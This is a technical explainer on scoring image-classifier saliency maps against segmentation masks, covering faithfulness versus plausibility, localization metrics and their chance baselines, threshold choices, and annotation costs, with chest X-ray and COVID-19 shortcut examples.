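# Evaluating saliency maps with segmentation masks when no expert has marked the important regions

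## What saliency maps claim and why they are hard to check

A saliency map shows how much each part of an image mattered to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that gives an image a score for each label on a fixed list. A saliency method gives every pixel or region of the image a number for its importance to one of those scores. These numbers make up the saliency map, which usually appears as a heatmap over the image. People use these maps to find out whether a classifier works for good reasons, and in medicine developers offer them as a safeguard against its mistakes.

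When a classifier flags a chest X-ray for a lung lesion, it may also display a heatmap, shown as a red patch over part of one lung. A radiologist has to decide whether to believe the patch. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, and tested them on images from there, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the network and the site. Radiologists had outlined the abnormality for 520 findings in the Stanford images. The brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other. Radiologists who marked the single most representative point hit the outline 88.8% of the time.

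The first network's heatmap missed the outline about four times in ten, but those misses don't prove the heatmap was wrong. The network may have used something outside the outline, in which case a heatmap that highlighted it was right about the network. Or the network may have used the lesion and the heatmap missed it. The hit rate is the same in both cases, which causes most of the difficulty in evaluating saliency maps.

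### How saliency methods produce a map

The methods below all work on an already trained network. None of them needs a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels in an image that belong to an object, organ or lesion.

The simplest approach uses the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed it for all pixels in a single backward pass through the network and took its size as each pixel's importance. But a gradient describes only very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. The paper's method,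 Integrated Gradients, moves in small steps from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. It averages each pixel's gradients along the way and multiplies the average by how much that pixel's value changed. These scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real image and the baseline, so in the one-input example the input gets a score of 1.

Class activation methods work from inside the network. A convolutional network passes an image through successive layers of filters, and its last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern at each location. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, adds these grids together, weighting each by how strongly it affects the class score:

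$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of grid positions. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient of the score with respect to that feature map. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 2 and −1. At a position where their values are 3 and 1, the saliency map's value is 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. Where their values are 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so the saliency map's value is 0. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they wanted only evidence for the class, and negative positions probably belong to another class in the image. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the networks they mostly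 used), and software stretches it to the size of the image.

Some networks compute a class score by averaging each feature map and adding up the weighted averages. In these networks, the weighted sum in Grad-CAM is the class score spread out over the grid, up to a constant. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map in such networks is not independent evidence about the decision. A bright cell also doesn't mean that the pixels underneath it produced the score, since by the last layer each cell has mixed in information from a much wider area of the image.

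Perturbation methods change the image and leave the network's internals alone. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a technique now called occlusion. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". Later methods vary this procedure. LIME, for instance, perturbs patches of the image and fits a linear model to the effects, as Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) describe in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*.

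### Plausibility and faithfulness

A saliency map can be judged on plausibility, which is how well it matches what people consider the right evidence, and on faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language systems in slightly different words and complained that many researchers conflated the two. The distinction applies to images with little change.

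Faithfulness and plausibility can diverge, as a set of COVID-19 classifiers shows. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on X-rays whose positive and negative cases came from different collections, as several published systems had done. The saliency maps often highlighted the laterality markers, small letters that show which side of the patient is which, and these differed in style between the collections. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the direction of the new marker, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. A map that highlights the marker is therefore faithful, at least about that feature, but implausible, because radiologists don't use these markers to diagnose infection.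 A map of the same classifier that highlighted only the lungs would reassure most readers, but it would leave out something that demonstrably changed the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the same problem in breast MRI, where a heatmap can closely match a lesion even though altering the highlighted region barely affects the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they would exclude human-provided correct answers from faithfulness tests. They seem right about the limits of human judgment, but they may underestimate how useful it is to look at the maps. DeGrave and colleagues noticed the markers that way, although they needed the swap to show that the markers mattered.

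They also expect perfect faithfulness to be unachievable, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information, and they prefer to measure it by degree. Below, "faithful" means faithful enough for some purpose.

A plausible map can also be mistaken for a sign that the prediction is correct. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether plausible maps accompany correct predictions by measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, relative to the area the chest covered. For their convolutional network, a randomly chosen correct flag had a more concentrated map than a randomly chosen false one about 48% of the time at the home hospital and 62% of the time on the Hanoi images. Chance would be 50% in both cases, and the network's confidence did better than the maps, at 65% and 69%. Concentration on the chest is a loose test of plausibility. Concentration on a smaller region around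 the suspected lesion might work better, but a hospital doesn't have that region marked when a new X-ray comes in.

### Why nobody has the correct map

A label records what is in an image, and a segmentation mask records where it is. Neither records which pixels the trained network used, even if the mask is drawn more carefully.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, use the example of a classifier that identifies baseball bats. Bats tend to appear in photographs alongside a hitter and a glove, so a network could learn to predict "bat" from those two instead of from the bat itself. The correct saliency map would then highlight the hitter and the glove, and even a flawless mask of the bat would be the wrong thing to compare it with. High accuracy doesn't show whether the network relies on the bat, because the hitter and the glove may also predict the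 label very well in the test images.

Sometimes a mask is unhelpful even though it contains the evidence the classifier uses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using image-search results, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, suggesting that the classifier relied on gender. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, which is decent indirect evidence that the maps had correctly identified the problem. A mask of the person would have included the face, so a map's agreement with the mask would have looked like success despite the classifier's bias.

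Every pixel enters the network's calculation, so even with all the weights available, "used" needs a definition before anyone can compute it. The families of methods above supply different definitions, based on a tiny change to the pixel, a path from a black image, or a grey square placed on top. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two methods disagree about a fully known function, the smaller of two numbers. Both numbers start at 0, and the first rises to 1 while the second rises to 3, so the result goes from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit for that change to the first number, while Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, splits it evenly. The paper calls a preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

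The correct saliency map also depends on what the user wants to know. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has no consensus on what saliency maps are for. Fur texture might explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat", so one image can have several correct maps.

These problems matter because the methods disagree in practice. For the convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues, the concentration of LIME maps on the chest correlated only weakly with that of Grad-CAM and of SHAP, another widely used saliency method (rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.45, depending on the site and the pair). *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that Grad-CAM maps of one classifier often highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. Finer gradient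 maps highlighted similar areas, but also monitor wiring, tubes and annotations on the X-ray. A reader who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might well have thought better of that classifier.

When a saliency map does badly in an evaluation, it is hard to tell why. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the model's errors from the saliency method's errors, or either of these from artefacts of altering the image, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead. Axioms can rule out some methods, but they can't be used to confirm that the map for a particular X-ray is right.

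In research on saliency maps, "ground truth" usually means that someone knows where an object such as a dog or a lesion is, and rarely that anyone knows what the network relied on. Yet Zhao and colleagues describe a line of evaluations that treat object masks as known, correct explanations.

### What "no expert annotation" can mean

Researchers say that they have no expert annotation in at least three situations, and the remedies differ.

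Some datasets include masks of the objects but no marks showing which regions are evidence for the label. For example, someone may have outlined every bat in a photo collection, or every lung in a set of X-rays, for another purpose. Nobody has recorded which part of the bat or lung should decide the label, or whether anything outside it should count as well. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where their method also highlighted pixels on the leaf. Whether that is an error depends on whether the network used the leaf, which can't be determined from the butterfly's outline.

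In another case, the masks don't exist, but experts could be paid to draw them. The NIH test set used by Chapagai and colleagues has 21,834 X-rays with labels that software extracted from radiology reports. Only 171, under 1%, have any marked location, and those marks are boxes instead of outlines. The rest include hundreds of images labelled with a collapsed lung, which a radiologist could often outline given the time.

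The last situation is harder because no expert could draw the region. Some of the COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues used got their labels from laboratory tests alone, so an image could count as positive without showing any sign a radiologist would recognise. They also found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and could still do so in images from other sources. Either could serve as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not the evidence people intend the model to use. The direction of the beam affects the whole picture, so it is not obvious what anyone would outline for it.

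An evaluator without expert annotation can proceed in a few ways. Where an outline makes sense, the evaluator can borrow existing masks, pay people to draw new ones or generate them with a segmentation model, then score each saliency map against the mask. The mask is then the reference region, the set of pixels that the evaluator compares the map with, whatever their source. The evaluator can also construct test images to control what the network must rely on, as Kim and colleagues did with letters and white boxes on a black background. A third method needs no reference region. The evaluator changes the pixels that the map ranks highest and records whether the model's output changes. The last two methods are possible even when no expert could draw the region, and they test more directly what the network used, though each relies on its own assumptions.

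## Scoring a saliency map against a segmentation mask

A localization score measures how well a saliency map agrees with a reference region. To compute one, the evaluator resizes the map to match the image, handles negative values, normalizes the result, picks a threshold if the score needs one, and calculates the score. The evaluator then averages the scores over many images. Every step involves a choice, and some of these choices change which saliency method scores highest.

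A small example illustrates most of the scores. In an image of 100 pixels, the mask covers 20. Of the saliency map's total saliency, 45% falls inside the mask, as do 11 of its 20 highest-scoring pixels. 30 pixels score above a chosen threshold, and 12 of those are inside the mask. In the formulas, $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $N$ is the number of pixels in the image, $M$ is the set of pixels in the reference region, and $K$ is the size of that set. Here $N = 100$ and $K = 20$.

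### Preparing the map

In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Nearest-neighbour interpolation gives a blocky map because it copies each cell's value to every pixel beneath it, while bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring cells into a smooth map. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, point out that the choice of interpolation can also affect the result of thresholding, and they recommend using the same interpolation for every method in a comparison.

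Gradient methods usually return three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, some of which may be negative. Comparing the map with a mask requires a single number per pixel that is zero or more. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus on how to convert the three values into one, so they tried ten ways. For a pixel with values 2, −3 and −1, adding them and then replacing a negative sum with zero gives 0. Replacing the negative values with zero before adding gives 2. Taking the largest absolute value gives 3, which counts evidence against the class as importance. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) used the largest absolute value for gradient maps and reports that the mean gave worse results.

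Arras and colleagues reported whichever of the ten ways gave the highest score for each method. That shows every method at its best, but someone without masks couldn't make the same choice. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) trained networks to bring their saliency maps closer to masks. They set negative values to zero to keep only evidence for the class, which is much the same reason Grad-CAM does so.

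Normalizing a map can change its score. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes two common methods. One divides each map by its highest value. The other, min-max normalization, also shifts the lowest value to zero. Dividing by a constant has no effect on mass accuracy or on any score that depends only on the order of the pixels, but the shift changes mass accuracy. Suppose the lowest-scoring pixel in the example holds 0.2% of the total saliency. Subtracting that amount from all 100 pixels leaves 80% of the original total, and 41 of those 80 percentage points are inside the mask. Mass accuracy rises from 0.45 to 0.51, even though heatmaps of the two versions would look identical.

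Mass accuracy is undefined for a map that is zero everywhere, because it requires dividing zero by zero. Arras and colleagues found that Grad-CAM returned such maps for some of their images, and min-max normalization also turns a perfectly uniform map into all zeros. The evaluator has to decide whether to count these images as failures or leave them out of the average. Leaving them out will make a method that often returns empty maps look much better.

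### Pointing game, mass accuracy and rank accuracy

The pointing game, also called the hit rate, uses only the highest-scoring pixel. An image counts as a hit if that pixel falls inside the reference region and as a miss otherwise:

$$\text{Pointing accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* introduced the pointing game and widened every reference region by 15 pixels on each side, to be fairer to methods with very coarse maps. *There and Back Again* (2020) kept this margin. The margin makes little difference for a large object, but for an object of 20 by 20 pixels it enlarges the region to about six times the object's area.

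The pointing game requires very little processing of the map and doesn't penalize a map for highlighting only part of an object. But it considers only the pixel with the highest saliency, so a map with its peak on a dog and nearly all its remaining saliency on the grass still scores a hit. Pixels can also tie for the highest value. When a 7-by-7 map is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels with nearest-neighbour interpolation, at least 1,024 pixels share the top value, and the software's rule for picking one of them may determine whether the map scores a hit.

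Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole map. It is the share of the total saliency that lies inside the reference region:

$$\text{Mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i}$$

Relevance rank accuracy uses the order of the pixels and ignores their exact values. The evaluator takes the $K$ highest-scoring pixels, as many as the reference region contains, and calculates the share of them that fall inside it:

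$$\text{Rank accuracy} = \frac{|\text{Top}_K \cap M|}{K}$$

Arras and colleagues devised mass accuracy and rank accuracy for artificial scenes in which they knew which objects were relevant. In the 100-pixel example, mass accuracy is 0.45 and rank accuracy is 11/20, or 0.55.

Mass accuracy favors maps that concentrate their saliency on a few pixels inside the mask. A map that puts all its saliency on one such pixel scores a perfect 1. Squaring the values also raises the score of many maps. For a map with only two nonzero pixels, a 3 inside the mask and a 1 outside, squaring raises mass accuracy from 3/4 to 9/10. Squaring doesn't change rank accuracy, because it leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, but rank accuracy ignores how large the differences between pixels are. A map with the value 1.01 everywhere inside the mask and 1 everywhere outside gets a perfect rank accuracy, although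 a reader would see almost no contrast. If the mask covers a fifth of the image, that map's mass accuracy is about 0.20.

These are extreme cases, and real maps may rarely resemble them. In the chest X-ray experiments of Baniecki and colleagues, the two scores mostly rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. Reporting both is still useful because a large gap between them is a sign that a few very bright pixels, or weak saliency spread over the whole image, account for the result.

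### Intersection over union and the choice of threshold

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, so the evaluator first has to turn the map into one. Keeping every pixel with a value of at least $\tau$ gives a highlighted region $B$. The score divides the area that $B$ and $M$ share by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}$$

In the example, the two regions together cover 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 pixels, so IoU is 12/38, or about 0.32. Some papers report the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, here 24/50 or 0.48. For a single image, Dice and IoU rank maps in the same order.

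Covering more of the object raises a map's IoU, but a classifier may need only part of the object. Suppose a network recognises a dog by its face, which takes up 5 of the mask's 20 pixels. A map that highlights exactly those 5 pixels has an IoU of 5/20, or 0.25. The example map has a higher IoU, even though 18 of its highlighted pixels are on the background. Arras and colleagues make this objection and designed their two scores to avoid it.

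Large highlighted regions can also inflate IoU. In response, *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Compact IoU", which divides the shared area by the highlighted area alone, giving 12/30, or 0.40, in the example. This score is the same as precision, and it is easy to game, since a map with just one highlighted pixel scores a perfect 1 if that pixel is inside the mask. On saliency maps for visual concepts such as "horn", their model scored slightly below a competitor on IoU (16.2% against 17.1%) but above it on Compact IoU (44.6% against 39.3%).

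The threshold matters at least as much as the formula. Evaluators set it in roughly three ways.

Many papers use a fixed threshold. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) lists six earlier papers that used 0.2. Choe and colleagues argue that this is misleading because the best threshold depends heavily on the data and the network, and a fixed value can put some methods at a disadvantage. An experiment in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* supports their argument. It set the threshold at a multiple of each map's average value and tuned that multiple on held-out images for each of six methods. The best multiples ranged from 0 to 5. Software defaults are worth checking for the same reason. teex, a Python library for evaluating explanations, treats every pixel above 0.01 as highlighted unless the user changes the setting. On a smooth map scaled from 0 to 1, that could include nearly the whole image.

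Otsu's method picks a threshold for each map from the map's own values. It tries every possible split of the pixels into a bright group and a dark group and keeps the one with the largest between-class variance:

$$\sigma_B^2(\tau) = w_0\, w_1\, (\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels in the two groups, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the groups' average values. Wall and colleagues prefer this method to a fixed threshold of 0.5 because saliency values have no standard distribution that would make 0.5 a natural cutoff. It needs no masks, which helps when masks are scarce, but it will divide any map that isn't flat, including one made of noise. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) also argues that automatic thresholds underestimate how well a method can locate objects, because they ignore the context within the image.

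The third option is to tune the threshold on a validation set, a separate group of images with masks. Choe and colleagues studied object localization with networks trained only on image labels and found that researchers had chosen thresholds inconsistently, sometimes by checking results on the test images. Newer methods had reportedly raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 49.4% to 62.3%. But when Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same number of annotated images and used the best threshold for each, none of the five newer methods was a major improvement on class activation mapping, the 2016 predecessor of Grad-CAM. Much of the reported progress had apparently come from the tuning.

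Their remedy for the threshold uses the best value on the test set. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* argues that this overestimates performance, because a real user would have no reference boxes to find that value with. The same concern applies to any setting chosen using the mask. Wall and colleagues tried eleven settings of their method on every image and kept the best IoU, but ran Grad-CAM only once per image. For one network, the average IoU was 46.8% for their method and 39.0% for Grad-CAM. They present the procedure as a simulation of a user who adjusts the setting by hand, but that user would have to know where the mask is.

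Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, avoid the threshold altogether. With the map scaled from 0 to 1 and $m_i$ equal to 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, they compute

$$\text{Soft IoU} = \frac{\sum_i \min(s_i, m_i)}{\sum_i \max(s_i, m_i)}$$

When the only reference region is a box, Choe and colleagues draw the tightest box around the largest connected highlighted area and count the image as a success if the two boxes have an IoU of at least 0.5. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* used a similar test on ImageNet photographs and found that the best method at pointing could be among the worst at drawing boxes. The contrastive version of its method, which subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", scored 85.1% in the pointing game on one dataset, against 79.3% for the plain version. But its boxes were wrong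 57.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the plain version. A method that picks out the most distinctive part of an object will do well at pointing and badly at coverage, so neither result alone shows which version is better.

### Scores that cover every threshold

An evaluator can also try all the thresholds and summarize the results in one number. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does this with two rates. The true positive rate is the share of the reference region that the map highlights, and the false positive rate is the share of the remaining image that it highlights. At the example's threshold these are 12/20 = 0.60 and 18/80 = 0.225. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve through such pairs, and AUC is the area beneath it. This area equals the probability that a random pixel inside the region scores higher than a random pixel outside it, with ties counting half:

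$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K(N-K)} \sum_{i \in M} \sum_{j \notin M} \Big( \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j] \Big)$$

The version called AUC-Judd comes from research on eye movements, where a "saliency model" predicts which parts of a picture people will look at. The places where people looked serve as the mask. *A Psychophysically Oriented Saliency Map Prediction Model* (2020) describes how the thresholds come from the map's own values, and every location where nobody looked counts as a negative. Some evaluators now score classifier explanations against gaze as well. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) did this for photographs of Mexican buildings in *There is More to Attention*, and sensibly list the AUC under plausibility, separate from their tests of faithfulness.

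AUC can make a poor map look good when the mask is small. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, the mask covers 10 of them, and the map ranks 50 background pixels above the entire mask. The map still ranks the mask above the other 940 background pixels, so its AUC is about 0.95. But its rank accuracy is 0, and a reader who looked only at the brightest areas would miss the object.

Precision and recall are less forgiving here. With $B_\tau$ for the region highlighted at threshold $\tau$, they are

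$$\text{Prec}(\tau) = \frac{|B_\tau \cap M|}{|B_\tau|} \qquad\qquad \text{Rec}(\tau) = \frac{|B_\tau \cap M|}{K}$$

and the area under the precision-recall curve, or average precision, is

$$\text{AP} = \sum_l \text{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\text{Rec}(\tau_l) - \text{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

where the thresholds $\tau_l$ run from high to low. In the 1,000-pixel image, average precision is only about 0.10. In the 100-pixel example, precision is 0.40 and recall is 0.60 at the chosen threshold, and both are 0.55 when the map highlights exactly 20 pixels, which is where rank accuracy sits on the curve.

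Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of all images before computing precision and recall, so images with large objects carry more weight. Normalization also matters again, because a value of 0.5 has to mean roughly the same thing in every image. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), a later account of the same protocol, computes precision and recall separately for each class.

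### Chance levels

A mass accuracy of 0.45 is better than it sounds, because an uninformative map would score lower. A uniform map gives every pixel the same value, so the share of its saliency inside the mask equals the mask's share of the image, $K/N$. The table compares the example map with this chance baseline.

| Score | Example map | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.55 | 0.20 |
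| Precision | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.30 for 30 random pixels |
| IoU | 0.32 | about 0.14 for 30 random pixels, 0.20 for the whole image |

The chance score is also 0.20 in the pointing game and approximately 0.20 for average precision. For AUC, it is 0.5 whatever the size of the mask.

Suppose the evaluator has only a box around the object, not its outline. The box covers 36 pixels and contains 62% of the saliency, so mass accuracy rises from 0.45 to 0.62 even though the map and the network haven't changed. But a uniform map's score also rises, from 0.20 to 0.36. The ratio of the map's score to the uniform map's score therefore falls from 0.45/0.20 = 2.25 to 0.62/0.36, or about 1.72. It falls because the 16 extra pixels contain 17% of the saliency, barely more than the 16% a uniform map would put there.

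The ratio is useful, but it doesn't make the two scores comparable, because it can't exceed $N/K$, which is 5 for the outline and about 2.8 for the box. Another common correction subtracts the chance level and divides by the largest possible improvement over it. The result is (0.45 − 0.20)/0.80, about 0.31, for the outline and (0.62 − 0.36)/0.64, about 0.41, for the box, so by this measure the map did better against the box. The two corrections measure different things, and neither justifies comparing one study's scores against outlines with another's scores against boxes. It is safer to compare methods on the same images with the same reference regions, and the table of results should include the share of the image those regions cover.

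### Baselines for a table of results

The uniform map is the first of five baselines that belong in any table of localization scores.

Random maps have about the same average score, but they also show how much scores vary by chance. With 100 images and a chance level of 0.20, the hit rate of random maps has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a method with a hit rate of 0.26 may be no better than random. The random maps should be as coarse as the real ones, because a few large blobs produce more variable scores than fine noise.

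The table also needs a centred blob because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* tested a baseline that always points to the centre of the image. This baseline scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, where the reference regions were boxes. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, scored 68.1% with one of the networks. On COCO, a collection of more crowded scenes with segmentation masks, the centre scored only 27.7%. On a harder subset of the PASCAL photographs, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and shares it with an object of another category, the centre still scored 42.6%.

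Gaze research has the same problem. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) notes that a synthetic map of the centre scores fairly well under AUC-Judd. Shuffled AUC addresses this by taking its negatives from the places where people looked in other images. According to *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), this brings a centre map down to chance. An evaluator with masks could similarly take negatives from pixels that other images' masks cover. However, shuffled AUC may overcorrect by favouring maps that lean towards the edges.

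An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no information about the classifier. If an object is detailed and its background is plain, the detector will put most of its marks on the object. If a saliency method scores no higher than the detector, its score may depend only on the image. Stalder and colleagues cite tests in which some saliency methods depended little on what the network had learned.

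The last baseline is the mask itself, which gets the highest score a map could get. For a coarse method, it helps to shrink the mask to 7 by 7 cells and enlarge it to its original size before scoring it, because a 7 by 7 map can't follow a fine outline.

Stalder and colleagues scored the mask itself, three constant maps (all zeros, all halves and all ones) and several saliency methods on the 210 PASCAL test images that have pixel-level masks. The masks cover about a third of the image on average. With the VGG-16 network, the map of ones, which highlights everything, had a soft IoU of 33.7%. Grad-CAM got 28.8%, and two other methods also scored below the map of ones. The map of halves got 23.4%. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels on which map and mask agree, had the opposite bias, toward maps that highlight little. The map of zeros scored 66.3%, ahead of three of the saliency methods. On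 1,000 COCO images it beat every method in the table, including the one Stalder and colleagues had developed.

Stalder and colleagues also used a score that needs no reference region. It combines the size of the highlighted area with the network's confidence when it sees only that area, and lower values are better. The true mask scored −0.98, while Grad-CAM scored −1.41 and another method −1.88. Small highlighted areas scored so well that the mask was far from the best possible result. They acknowledge that some scores favour large regions and others small ones, and suggest reading them together. That seems reasonable as long as the constant maps stay in the table, because without them a reader couldn't tell that a soft IoU of 28.8% is worse than the score for highlighting the whole picture.

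### Which images to score and how to average them

Averages over images and averages over classes can differ a lot. If a method hits 80% of 90 dog pictures and 20% of 10 frisbee pictures, its hit rate is 74% over images and 50% over classes. The pointing game conventionally averages over classes, which stops a common and easy class from dominating but makes the result here depend heavily on the 10 frisbee pictures.

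The evaluator also has to decide whether to include images that the network misclassified. In older work on object localization, an image counted as a success only if both the label and the box were correct. Choe and colleagues object that this mixes classification with localization. Suppose one network classifies 90% of images correctly and locates 60% of objects, while another manages 70% of each. If the two kinds of error are independent, the first scores 54% and the second 49%, although the second has the better maps. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless weight their scores by classification accuracy so that the scores reflect whether the predictions are right.

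Restricting the evaluation to correct predictions will usually raise the score. When a network mistakes a dog for a sheep, it may have relied on the grass, and a faithful map would then score badly. If the average mass accuracy is 0.50 on 80 correctly classified images and 0.25 on 20 misclassified ones, the score is 0.45 with the errors included and 0.50 without them. Leaving out the errors removes some of the cases where a faithful map scores badly, but not all, because a network can also rely on grass and be right. To compare two networks this way, the evaluator should use only images that both classify correctly, so that both are scored on the same images.

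When a prediction is wrong, it also matters which class the map explains. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* uses the map for the true label, whether or not the network predicted it. If the network mistakes a dog for a sheep, the dog's mask is then a sensible target, but the map explains a decision the network didn't make. Arras and colleagues instead explain the answer the network gave, which in an ordinary photograph could mean comparing a map for "sheep" with the mask of a dog.

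If an X-ray classifier reports a lesion in a healthy lung, the mask is empty and none of these scores is meaningful. An evaluation against lesion masks therefore leaves out the classifier's false alarms, which were very common in the tests by Chapagai and colleagues.

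## Masks drawn by people and what they cost

The meaning of a localization score depends on what the annotator was asked to mark. One annotator might be asked to outline a dog and another to mark the parts that make it recognisable as a dog, but both tasks produce the same kind of file. Human references for saliency maps come in five main kinds.

| Reference | Question the annotator answers |
|---|---|
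| Box | Which rectangle contains the object or lesion? |
| Object outline | Which pixels belong to the object? |
| Lesion outline | Where does a specialist see the abnormality that the label names? |
| Marked evidence | Which parts of the image explain the label? |
| Gaze record | No question about evidence. An eye tracker records where a person looks during some task |

Annotators address a question like the one a saliency map is supposed to answer only when they mark evidence, and even then they give their own reasons rather than the network's.

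Gaze is the least direct record of which regions people treat as evidence. People also look at regions to rule them out, as a radiologist does with healthy parts of a lung, so a long look at a region doesn't show that it is evidence. *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) describes a substitute called VQA-HAT, in which participants saw a blurred picture and sharpened the regions they needed to answer a question about it. Those regions are closer to evidence because participants had to choose what to reveal. The paper gives no cost for VQA-HAT, and gaze recording has no standard price per image.

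One image may also need several evidence masks. Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, asked experts in art and design to mark the regions that explain why a photograph has a composition label such as "diagonal" or "symmetric". When a photograph had two labels, its two masks overlapped with an average Dice coefficient of only 0.37. By contrast, the outline of a dog is the same whether the label is "husky", "dog" or "animal".

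### Time and money

The best-known figures for how long people take to draw masks come from *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which reports that crowd workers needed over 22 hours to outline 1,000 objects, or about 79 seconds each. At that rate, the planned 2.5 million objects would take at least 55,000 hours. To save money, only one worker drew each outline. Three to five others then judged it, and rejected outlines went back into the pool to be redrawn. If a worker repeatedly drew poor outlines, the organisers discarded all of that worker's outlines.

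*Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) breaks the annotation time down further. Labelling the categories took 28.8 seconds per object and finding each object took 14.4. Drawing a box then took 7 seconds, while drawing an outline took 79.2. An outline therefore takes about eleven times as long as a box if someone has already labelled and found the objects, but only 2.4 times as long starting from nothing (122.4 seconds compared with 50.2). Annotators can also draw the box and then classify ten points as object or background, which adds 9 seconds but doesn't give a full outline.

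The drawing time is manageable for an evaluation, which needs far fewer masks than a training set. At COCO's speed, 500 outlines would take 11 hours and 500 boxes about one hour. But these figures are more than a decade old, apparently leave out checks by other workers, and apply to objects that almost anyone can recognise.

Marking evidence can also be cheap because it doesn't require a precise boundary. Mohseni and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.40 for a set of 12 images, aiming for $10 an hour, which implies about 12 seconds per image. Two images in each set were attention checks, and every image needed ten annotators, so a finished mask took about 2.4 minutes of work and cost about $0.40 in wages. These figures exclude the work of two of the researchers, who drew exact object outlines for the same images.

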